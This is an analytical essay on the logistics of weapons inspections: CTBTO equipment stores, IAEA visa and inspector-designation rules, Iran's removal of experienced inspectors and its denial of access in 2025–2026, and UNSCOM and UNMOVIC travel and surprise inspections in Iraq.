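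The preparations were far from the treaty's timetable. For example, even after its transport contractor had agreed to supply vehicles, the CTBTO preferred to give at least ten working days' notice of each order. That is two weeks, longer than the nine days from an inspection request to the start of work under the treaty.

In a real inspection, the inspected state would have to provide or arrange transport, lodging and meals, and the CTBTO would repay these costs. *On-Site Inspections*, a US government commentary on the protocol, explains repayment as protection for poorer states. Relying on the host avoids months of tenders, but it also lets the inspected state choose the lorries that carry the inspectors' instruments. In Namibia the CTBTO planned to hire most of its own vehicles, so the exercise did little to test the host's duty.

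Sri Lanka's withdrawal shows the same difference. The organisers could find another country and start the preparations again, but an inspectorate investigating a possible explosion has to go to the suspected site.

### The store at Seibersdorf

The CTBTO keeps its inspection equipment at its Technology Support and Training (TeST) Centre in Seibersdorf, south of Vienna. During the exercise in Namibia, the centre and the Vienna headquarters were to support the team remotely.

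For inspectors to leave quickly, much of the work has to be done beforehand, while the equipment is in storage. Technicians must keep the instruments calibrated and their paperwork current, or the CTBTO could not certify them when a request came. Batteries run down and calibrations expire, so technicians can't seal a crate and leave it for ten years.

The packing also affects how quickly the team can start work after landing. In early 2026, the CTBTO invited suppliers to make transport cases for computer servers and deliver them to Seibersdorf (*GIMO Custom Server Rack Cases*, 2026). A rack case holds the servers in the frame in which they run, so technicians don't have to take the system apart in Austria and rebuild it in a desert.

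### One store or several?

New START inspectors could store equipment at the airports they would use, because each country had only two such airports. The Test-Ban Treaty would cover nearly the whole world, so the CTBTO could not keep a set of instruments at every point of entry, but it could keep sets in a few regional stores, perhaps one each in Africa, Asia and the Americas.

A regional store would shorten the flight but would not always get the team there sooner. In the earlier example, where the equipment takes 72 hours to prepare, suppose a regional store cuts the flight from ten hours to three. If the Council decides at hour 24, the team lands at hour 75 instead of hour 82. If the Council decides at hour 96, the team lands at hour 120 from either store, because it cannot land until the 24-hour notice period ends. Even an 18-hour flight would fit within that period if the flight plan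 were filed at the same time as the notification.

Cutting the preparation time would help more than adding a regional store. If the Council decides at hour 24, preparing the cargo at a central store in 48 hours instead of 72 would bring the landing forward by 24 hours, more than three times the saving from the regional store. A standing contract with a freight airline might achieve this at lower cost than a second warehouse. A regional store could even be slower if few large freighters served the nearest airport and one had to fly in empty to collect the equipment.

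Several stores would also need several sets of rarely used instruments, with technicians to maintain each set. In Seibersdorf the same staff can repair the equipment, train inspectors on it and certify it. A single store also makes it easier to convince an inspected state that nobody has tampered with the instruments, because fewer people have handled them.

Reliability is a stronger argument for regional stores than speed. A fire, a strike or a closed airport in Austria could stop every inspection at once. An airspace dispute like the one that affected Russian inspectors in 2022 could do the same if neighbouring states refused to let the freighter through. But each regional store would depend on its host government, which might be an ally of the accused state and could hold up the equipment.

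Tents, generators and ordinary vehicles are bulky, easy to replace and of little use for faking a measurement. The CTBTO could keep them in regional stores, hire them, or ask the inspected state for them, since the protocol lets the notification list equipment that the state should make available. The state has to comply only as far as it can, so the team would still need another source for anything essential. Radiation detectors and gas analysers should stay in Seibersdorf, where the CTBTO can look after them and vouch for them. Storing the two kinds of equipment separately would make the first flight lighter without requiring several sets of the most expensive instruments.

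Even with equipment ready in either kind of store, inspections could not begin as soon as the treaty entered into force. The CTBTO would have up to 60 days to circulate its first list of proposed inspectors, and states would have another 30 days to object, so it could be about three months before any state had to accept an inspector.

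## Nuclear safeguards inspectors: visas, regional offices and Iran

The CTBTO has yet to carry out a real inspection, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, carries out inspections all year. It checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to bombs. These checks, which the IAEA calls safeguards, rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and on an agreement between the IAEA and each state.

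Iran's agreement, which the IAEA reproduced in *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the standard model of the early 1970s. Its limits on routine inspection give an idea of the workload. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", or 450 inspector-days if that is higher. For enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent count as 159. The formula gives 378 inspector-days for that amount, so the limit is 450.

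Inspectors who may spend 450 days a year at a single plant cannot wait for a new visa before each trip.

### Acceptance and visas under the older agreements

Under Iran's agreement, the IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector by name and gives the person's qualifications, nationality and grade. Iran has 30 days to reply. The Director General may then designate only those whom Iran has accepted, so an inspector cannot be designated if Iran does not reply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that does not reply is treated as having accepted the inspector.

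Iran may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, at any time and without giving a reason. The IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 states that oversee the IAEA's work, may then take "appropriate action".

The agreement requires Iran to grant or renew visas for designated inspectors "as quickly as possible". It sets no deadline in days and no minimum validity, and it does not mention multiple-entry visas. A government with similar terms could therefore issue a single-entry visa for each trip and still claim to have complied. If each visa took ten days, an inspector who made 12 trips a year would spend 120 days waiting for visas.

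### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared facilities. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*). The older agreements largely confined inspectors to agreed points in declared facilities. In response, the IAEA's members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state can add to its existing agreement. A committee worked on it from July 1996 to April 1997, and the IAEA's Board approved it in May 1997.

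Rosenthal and colleagues give several reasons why the negotiations succeeded. The United States pressed for an agreement at the highest level, and Iraq, having lost a war, could not influence the outcome. Governments that wanted a stronger IAEA found common ground with those that mainly wanted inspections to cost their industries less. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also agreed to accept at least some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

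The resistance was mostly about information and access. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that it verify them, but the final text requires regular reports only on exports, with no systematic verification. Neither of the text's equipment lists includes items that also have non-nuclear uses. The second volume of the history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), covers the major issues before the committee and has chapters on constitutional limits, advance notice and the protection of secrets, but none on accepting inspectors or issuing visas. Governments seem to have conceded the travel paperwork more easily than the access it made possible.

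The new travel rules are in Articles 11 and 12 of the *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (Centre for International Law text), which applies the model to 13 members of the European Union. The Director General notifies the states when the Board approves an official as an inspector. The official counts as designated unless the European Community, acting for the 13 states, rejects the appointment within three months. A state that requires a visa must then issue a multiple-entry one within a month of a request. The visa must be valid for at least one year and be renewed for as long as the designation lasts.

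| | Iran's 1974 agreement | 1998 protocol with EU states | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a proposed name | 30 days | 3 months | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Deadline for visas | "As quickly as possible" | 1 month from the request | 30 days from acknowledging the list |
| Minimum validity of visas | None | 1 year | 2 years |
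| When a later objection takes effect | At once | At once | After 30 days, and never for a team already announced |

The newer procedure can be slower than the old one. The protocol treats a notification sent by registered mail as received after seven days, then allows three months for objections and one month for the visa, so a new inspector may wait more than four months before travelling. But a government can no longer prolong the wait by failing to answer a letter. A predictable delay does little harm to an organisation that recruits and trains its inspectors long before it needs them.

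Under the protocol, a state can still ask the Director General, without giving a reason, to withdraw an inspector's designation.

### The offices in Toronto and Tokyo

A standing visa lets inspectors leave Vienna at any time, but they still have to travel to the site. The IAEA has had regional offices in Toronto since 1979 and in Tokyo since 1984, so that some inspectors can live near the plants they visit. The Toronto inspectors work mainly in Canada, and the Tokyo inspectors mainly in Japan.

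Canada and Japan both need frequent inspections. Canada's power reactors refuel while running, so spent fuel leaves the core throughout the year. Japan has many nuclear facilities, including a plant at Rokkasho designed to separate plutonium from spent fuel. A local office also gives inspectors a place to keep seals and portable radiation detectors, which they would otherwise have to bring from Austria.

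A regional office mainly saves working time. A flight from Vienna to Tokyo takes 12 hours or more, so a one-day inspection in Japan occupies an inspector from Vienna for about three days. An inspector who lives in Tokyo may need only one. If two inspectors made 50 such visits a year, the office would save 200 inspector-days.

The time saved in reaching a site is often smaller. Most safeguards inspections require at least 24 hours' notice, enough for a team from Vienna to reach many Japanese plants, so a shorter flight often doesn't get inspectors in any sooner, as with New START's gateways. The regional office helps more when an inspection needs no notice, or when a team must return to a plant the next day because a seal has broken.

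Regional offices also depend on communications. Under Article 14 of the protocol with the EU states, governments must allow inspectors to communicate freely with headquarters and regional offices. The rule also covers data that cameras and measuring devices send automatically. If a camera shows that nobody has opened a storage area, inspectors may not need to visit it as often.

### Inspections without notice

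Iran's agreement lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections unannounced, choosing them at random. The IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme. Where practicable, it must also tell the government the general periods in which to expect inspections, but it doesn't have to name the day. The government may send an escort with the inspectors if this does not delay them.

The inspector's travel arrangements determine whether such a visit can be a surprise. In an invented example, the visa takes ten days, the flight five hours, the airport checks one hour and the drive to the plant three hours, and the inspector leaves as soon as the visa is ready.

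| Inspector's position | First sign that an inspection may be coming | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad, needs a single-entry visa | Visa application | 249 hours |
| Abroad, holds a multiple-entry visa | Passport check on landing | 4 hours |
| Already in the country | Arrival at the gate | None |

The first two warnings are general, because neither a visa application nor a passport check reveals which plant the inspector will visit. A government that reads airline passenger lists would also learn of the second journey several hours earlier. Even inspectors already in the country can alert the government to an inspection if its drivers take them everywhere or police watch their hotel. But a government that sees inspectors every day learns little from their presence.

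On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors, who were in Iran almost continuously at the time, made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. They found that Iran had connected two cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Iran disputed their account. Samples taken at the plant the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. With a week's warning, operators might have returned the cascades to the declared arrangement. The inspectors also had to know enough about centrifuges to notice the difference.

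### How Iran thinned out the team

Later that year, Iran removed several of the people with that knowledge from its list. It had already withdrawn one experienced inspector's designation when the Board met in September 2023. The American ambassador told the meeting that Iran had also denied visas to IAEA officials, and suggested that it might be retaliating against particular people for doing their jobs (Holgate, 2023, *U.S. Statement*).

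Three days later, Iran withdrew the designations of several more inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. These inspectors had special knowledge of enrichment and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the measure "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

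Iran's foreign ministry presented the withdrawals as a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, The Jordan Times reported. It accused the four countries of using the IAEA for their own political ends, according to *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. This explanation had little to do with the inspectors' conduct.

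The IAEA could still inspect. But suppose a core group has 12 inspectors and the host removes four. The other eight must each do 50 per cent more work to cover the same visits. If they are already travelling as much as they can, a third of the work falls to newer colleagues or does not get done. The host has not turned anyone away from a plant and can cite every completed inspection as evidence of cooperation.

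The four inspectors are easier to replace than their expertise. Someone who has visited the same centrifuge halls for years can notice a new pipe or an unusual explanation from an operator that a newcomer with the same training may miss. Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023) reported that by November Grossi was calling the loss a "very serious blow" to the agency's work.

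The agreement protects poorly against this tactic. The Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections, but a state can remove the best inspectors while accepting enough others to keep the visits going. The Board would then have to decide whether having a weaker team impeded inspections. It would also have to choose the "appropriate action", a term the agreement does not define.

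Iran used the same power again in August 2025, when it accused two inspectors of breaching the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation. After an inspection at Fordow on 14 May, inspectors had taken some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's workspace at Fordow. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls Iran's decision unjustified, because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and the incident involved no breach of confidentiality.

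This objection at least concerned the inspectors' conduct. New START's narrow grounds for objection would probably not have allowed the 2023 withdrawals. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have allowed them, but its 30-day delay would have given the departing inspectors time to make another round of visits and brief their successors. A stricter rule could keep an inspector on the list until the state has accepted a replacement with similar experience.

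In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. Seven months later, war stopped nearly all IAEA inspections there.

### Strikes, a new law and a short-lived agreement

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA, rather than Iran, first stopped the inspections. It did so with Iran's agreement when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

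That changed on 2 July, when Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions had been met. In August, Iran proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged facilities "on a case by case basis". For damaged facilities, Iran would first send a report, and the two sides would then negotiate access. The plan would have kept the list of accepted inspectors but let Iran refuse individual visits.

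The table lists the main steps that followed. The dates in all but the last two rows come from the agency's 2025 report and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27–28 August 2025 | The IAEA carries out two inspections at the Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities |
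| 20 November 2025 | The Board adopts a resolution on Iran; Iran terminates the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; the IAEA stops its inspections |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors return to Bushehr |
| September 2026 | Inspectors visit Bushehr again; the Board refers Iran to the UN Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that Iran will not discuss monitoring while under military threat |

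The Cairo agreement had some effect. Grossi told the Board on 19 November 2025 that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the agreement the next day.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum containing broad agreements in principle to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The memorandum was too vague to settle whether inspectors would get access. Grossi said it gave them access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

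### Iran's legal argument and the IAEA's reply

Iran does not claim to have left the safeguards agreement. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that normal inspections would conflict with its essential security interests. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025).

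The IAEA replies that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. The agency has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, but only within the terms of the existing agreement.

On the general legal question, the IAEA has the better case. The safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and Iran's domestic law cannot change it. It has no emergency clause like the one in START I. Under Article 76, if unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, the two sides must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job. International law can excuse a state when an outside event makes it materially impossible to perform a duty, but "impracticable" is a lower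 standard than impossible.

Iran's argument is stronger for some places than for others. A bombed tunnel may be unsafe to enter, particularly if more bombs may fall. Iran also has reason to worry that a report on where it keeps its enriched uranium could help an attacker choose targets. Article 5 of the agreement allows the IAEA to share some specific information with its Board, on which the United States sits. In November 2026 Iran complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

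These concerns do not fully explain Iran's refusal. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had left 13 of them unaffected, including three units at Bushehr. As of June 2026, the agency had been unable to visit any of the other ten during that reporting period, although the 2025 attacks had left no rubble or damaged tunnels there to block inspectors. Fear of new attacks might still justify precautions at those sites, but Iran let inspectors into Bushehr even after attacks on its grounds in March and April.

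The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant is a similar case. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 the agency offered to start by examining the plant's design information elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Inspectors could have done that without going near a bombed building, but by November Iran had still not let them inspect the plant.

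### Access in late 2026

According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA inspected only one site in Iran, Bushehr, in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting. Inspectors were there from 12 to 15 September. The plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, which is far less worrying than the missing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. No inspector had returned to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

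The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. It would normally verify such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had gone 17 months without doing so. In February the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Iran did not grant the agency's request to visit.

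In September, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that many observers considered the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. At a council meeting on 27 October, Grossi repeated that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites.

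Visas and flights are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since inspectors reached Bushehr twice in the six months to September. The IAEA says it could resume its other work in Iran at short notice. But Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the older rules on inspectors are still in force. Even if Iran reopened every site, it could reject a proposed inspector, leave a letter unanswered or remove another expert from the list.

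## Resident inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council imposed inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Unlike Iran, Iraq had no right on paper to reject an inspector or to know in advance where a team was going. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected its chemical, biological and missile sites until 1998. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) did the same work from November 2002 to March 2003, and the IAEA handled nuclear sites throughout. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC both kept staff in Baghdad and flew their own aircraft, so their inspectors avoided most of the journey that others have to make.

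### The terms of entry

An exchange of letters, which the United Nations (1991) printed in its legal yearbook, set out the inspectors' practical rights. The Secretary-General proposed the terms on 6 May 1991, and Iraq's foreign minister accepted them on 17 May. The terms took effect from the arrival of the first UNSCOM staff, which was on 14 May according to a United Nations chronology, so the first inspection was already under way when the minister signed.

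Iraq had to allow UNSCOM's people, equipment and vehicles "unrestricted freedom of entry and exit without delay or hindrance". It could still require visas but had to issue them quickly. UNSCOM told Iraq the names of its experts, but Iraq had no period in which to object to them. Iraq therefore could not lawfully use visas to choose its inspectors.

Iraq's promise about visas was not unusual. In the same yearbook, Nepal promised visas "as speedily as possible" for a UN meeting in Kathmandu. For a session of the World Food Council, Denmark set a three-day limit for late applications and offered visas at the airport to anyone who had been unable to get one earlier. Iraq's letter set no deadline. The inspectors' unusual rights applied after passport control. They could travel anywhere in Iraq without notice, in their own vehicles and aircraft, and enter any site.

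### Bahrain, Habbaniyah and Baghdad

UNSCOM was at first only partly resident. In June 1993 it had 25 staff in Bahrain and 83 in Baghdad, according to its *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). Of those in Baghdad, 30 were helicopter crew, 23 were destroying chemical weapons and only eight were monitoring Iraqi industry. Most inspection teams gathered outside Iraq and flew in for a week or two.

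Bahrain hosted the field office under an agreement that the two sides extended six months at a time. Teams could train and plan there without Iraqi officials present. Thirteen of the 25 staff were the crew of a C-160, a military transport that could fly the roughly 1,000 kilometres to Baghdad in about two hours.

UNSCOM had the right to use its own aircraft but could not land them at the airport it wanted. Its flights landed at Habbaniyah, a military airfield some 80 kilometres west of Baghdad, so every arriving team began with a drive of an hour or more. The Los Angeles Times' *Aid Workers Get Back to Business in Baghdad* describes UN aid workers still arriving there in 1998. UNSCOM asked to use Rasheed, the airbase on the edge of the capital where it kept its helicopters. In August 1992 Iraq replied that the airfield was unserviceable. Sudanese Boeing 707s later used it, and when UNSCOM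 asked again, Iraqi officials answered that the decision would be political.

The helicopters helped most during surprise inspections. A crew flew over the site and watched for anyone removing equipment until the ground team had closed the exits. In September 1991, Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, but it gave way later that month under pressure from the Security Council. UNSCOM notified Iraq of the flights, and an Iraqi helicopter escorted them. The night before an aerial inspection, UNSCOM designated the areas it would fly over.

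An operation on 22 February 1993 shows how the parts worked together. UNSCOM had information that Iraq might be hiding banned missiles at three undeclared sites west of Baghdad. It flew in a team assembled at short notice, added inspectors from a mission that had finished the day before, and sent them all to the sites immediately. A helicopter and an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft watched from above. At 1.20 p.m. the Iraqi escort told the helicopter crew to keep away from one of the sites, then threatened to shoot them down while anti-aircraft guns tracked them. Iraq later let the helicopter cover part of the area, and the crew completed their task after refuelling. The inspectors found nothing banned, but they had no helicopter over one of the sites for part of the afternoon.

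Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993. UNSCOM then set up the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre. Resident inspectors visited factories and laboratories from there, so routine visits no longer began with a flight from Bahrain.

### Two weeks without flights in January 1993

While UNSCOM depended on that flight, Iraq could stop most inspections by closing one air route. It did so on 7 January 1993. The dates below come mainly from President Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Iraq's Compliance* (1993), with details from The Independent's *Iraq bars UN plane from its airports* (1993) and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. to Send Inspectors to Iraq Today* (1993).

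| Date in January 1993 | Days since the ban | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Iraq bars UN aircraft from landing |
| 8 | 1 | The Security Council calls the ban a material breach of the ceasefire, and repeats this on 11 January |
| 10 | 3 | Iraq turns down a chartered aircraft; inspectors wait in Bahrain |
| 13 | 6 | American and allied aircraft bomb air defence sites in southern Iraq |
| 15 | 8 | UNSCOM rejects Iraq's refusal to guarantee the safety of its flights |
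| 16 | 9 | UNSCOM rejects an Iraqi condition that its flights enter from Jordan |
| 17 | 10 | American cruise missiles hit a former nuclear equipment factory near Baghdad |
| 19 | 12 | Iraq accepts flights on the old terms |
| 21 | 14 | The inspectors fly in |

Iraq complained that the United States, Britain and France would not let Iraqi Airways resume flights, and it wanted the inspectors to travel on Iraqi aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Events* pointed out that this would have ruled out surprise inspections, since Iraq would have known who was coming and could have cancelled the flight.

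Iraq's later offers sounded more reasonable but would still have restricted UNSCOM's flights. On 16 January Iraq said it would admit UNSCOM's chartered aircraft case by case, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 January 1993 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1993). UNSCOM would have lost its standing right and needed permission for each flight, which Iraq could have delayed whenever it disliked the timing. The Jordanian route would have more than doubled the distance from Bahrain, to about 2,400 kilometres, and added nearly three hours at the speed of a C-160.

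Iraq's note of 19 January approved inspections "under the previous modalities", UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekeus told reporters (Aita's *U.N. Expects to Resume Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, 1993). The team of 70 that flew in two days later included 25 people sent to destroy chemical weapons.

Force probably had much to do with this outcome, but its effect cannot be isolated. The raid of 13 January was also a response to Iraqi missiles in the southern no-fly zone. The Independent reported that Iraq's UN ambassador offered to approve the flights around the time of that raid. Iraq nevertheless raised new conditions within days. It finally gave way on the eve of Bill Clinton's inauguration and called this a goodwill gesture towards him. France, one of the three allies enforcing the no-fly zones, said the United States had exceeded its authority with the missile strike.

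### Delay at the gate

Once inspectors could drive up to a site without warning, Iraq could gain time only by keeping them outside. In July 1992 it refused UNSCOM entry to the Ministry of Agriculture for more than three weeks. When inspectors got in, they found evidence consistent with somebody having removed material. In March 1996 teams waited up to 17 hours at five sites, almost twice as long as the INF Treaty allowed for the whole journey from the airport to a missile base.

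Documents can be removed or destroyed much faster. In December 1992, inspectors arriving at the former headquarters of a nuclear weapons project saw people carrying documents out. Iraq returned some documents, but the inspectors could not tell whether they were the same ones. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a river. Helicopter surveillance can detect a lorry leaving a site, but it can't prevent people inside from burning documents.

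### Resolution 1441 and the base in Cyprus

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. The Security Council set the terms for their return in Resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

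The resolution closed many of the gaps Iraq had used. UNMOVIC and the IAEA chose their own team members. They had unrestricted rights to enter and leave Iraq and to go immediately to any site, including the presidential sites from which Iraq had excluded UNSCOM. They could freely land and use aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. They could import equipment without restriction, and Iraq could not search the inspectors or their baggage. They could also freeze a site and the roads around it, which required Iraq to stop all ground and air movement there.

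In October 2002, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, and the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, set out the logistics in a letter, which Resolution 1441 made binding. Aircraft could land at Saddam International Airport in Baghdad, and UNMOVIC would decide where flights came from, which ruled out another dispute like the one over Jordan. The helicopters would again use Rasheed. Iraq had to supply free aircraft fuel, have escorts ready at night and on holidays, and provide buildings for any regional offices.

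UNMOVIC's rear base was at Larnaca in Cyprus. An L-100, the civilian version of the Hercules transport, flew between Larnaca and Baghdad under contract with a South African company. Canadian, Russian and British companies supplied eight helicopters. Surveillance cameras were stored at Larnaca before shipment to Baghdad, and after the inspectors left in March 2003, staff there looked after sensitive equipment brought out of Iraq, according to UNMOVIC (2003).

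The first inspections took place on 27 November, 19 days after the resolution, which had set a limit of 45. By late February UNMOVIC had 202 staff in Iraq from 60 countries, of whom 84 were inspectors, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Most of them worked from the Canal Hotel in Baghdad, which had housed UNSCOM's monitoring centre. Another 28 worked in Mosul, in the north, where UNMOVIC had opened an office in a hotel in early January. It planned a third office in Basra for March.

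By the final day of inspections, 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. It averaged between six and seven inspections a day. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites.

Even with a binding resolution, inspectors waited months to use some of their rights. Iraq raised difficulties about helicopters in the no-fly zones, including how its own officials would travel there, and the two sides settled these only in January. Iraq did not formally accept surveillance aircraft until 10 February. The first U-2 flew a week later, 101 days after the Council authorised such flights.

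### From the base to the site

Most of the terms in the formula for time to site were zero for a team already in Baghdad. The team gave no advance notice and needed no visa, flight clearance or airport check, and UNMOVIC needed no vote to approve each inspection. The only time required was for choosing a site, gathering the team, and driving or flying there by helicopter.

The IAEA (2003) reported that in January 2003 missile inspectors flew from Baghdad to the Al Kindi research facility, 400 kilometres to the north, where they met four colleagues who had driven from the Mosul office. At 200 kilometres an hour, the helicopter flight would take two hours. Driving from Baghdad at an average of 80 kilometres an hour would take five. At the same speed, the Mosul inspectors could have reached a site 40 kilometres from their office in half an hour. By these rough estimates, the regional office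 saved more time than the helicopter. A car leaving a hotel in Mosul also attracts less attention than a helicopter flying north.

By comparison, an OPCW team making a challenge inspection needs at least 12 hours plus the checks and the drive. The difference in site warning time is even larger, because UNMOVIC's was formally zero. It carried out all its inspections without notice, and Iraq learned that an undeclared site would be inspected only when the inspectors arrived and handed over a written notification. In practice, Iraq could watch the team leave and see which road it took, so sites in that direction might have had as much warning time as the drive allowed.

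### Keeping the destination secret

UNSCOM's staff lived in Iraqi hotels, where they received threatening calls at night, and items disappeared from their rooms and offices. Iraqi officials also pressed for advance notice of the sites UNSCOM would survey from the air, and for ten minutes' warning before each aerial inspection, but UNSCOM refused to accept that inspections needed notice.

UNMOVIC had better protection. UN guards watched its Baghdad offices day and night. Iraq had offered to refurbish the offices free of charge, but the Swiss government provided the workers instead, which would have made it harder to plant microphones. Inspectors used encrypted communications that did not depend on the Iraqi public network. Sending several teams out on the same day, or having teams from two bases meet at one site, made it harder to guess a destination from a single convoy.

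Iraqi escorts still went with the inspectors. They sometimes outnumbered the inspectors five to one, until Iraq agreed in January 2003 to cut the ratio to about one to one (Blix 2003, *Report by Hans Blix*). Even escorts who do not know the destination can report each turn by radio.

After more than 550 inspections, UNMOVIC concluded that its inspectors had in no case seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. On 5 February 2003, the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had shown the Security Council satellite images of a munitions depot at Taji and argued that Iraq might have been tipped off before an inspection. Blix replied nine days later that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movements they showed could have been routine. He added that Taji was a declared site, which Iraq would have expected inspectors to visit anyway.

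Blix had the stronger case in that exchange, but UNMOVIC's record is only a limited test of whether inspectors kept their plans secret. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A government with little to hide has little reason to act on a warning, so even if the plans had leaked, inspectors would have seen few signs that Iraq had been warned.

### The cost of borrowed staff and intelligence

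Much of UNSCOM's speed depended on help from governments. In June 1993 it paid for only 50 of its 140 posts, and governments lent it staff for the other 90. Its analysts asked national agencies for information, and the United States helped process the U-2's photographs. When Iraq accused UNSCOM in January 1993 of employing CIA agents, Ekeus denied it but said he welcomed briefings from "various services".

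In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave and that the U-2 flights end. It expelled the Americans on 13 November, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the other staff. Just over a week later, after Russia had intervened with Baghdad, about 70 inspectors, six of them American, returned from Bahrain by chartered jet (RFE/RL). The Council on Foreign Relations lists the accusation that inspectors were spying among the disputes that preceded the end of inspections in 1998, along with weakening international support for the threat of force. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. These reports supported the accusation, which Iraq had also used as an excuse for obstruction.

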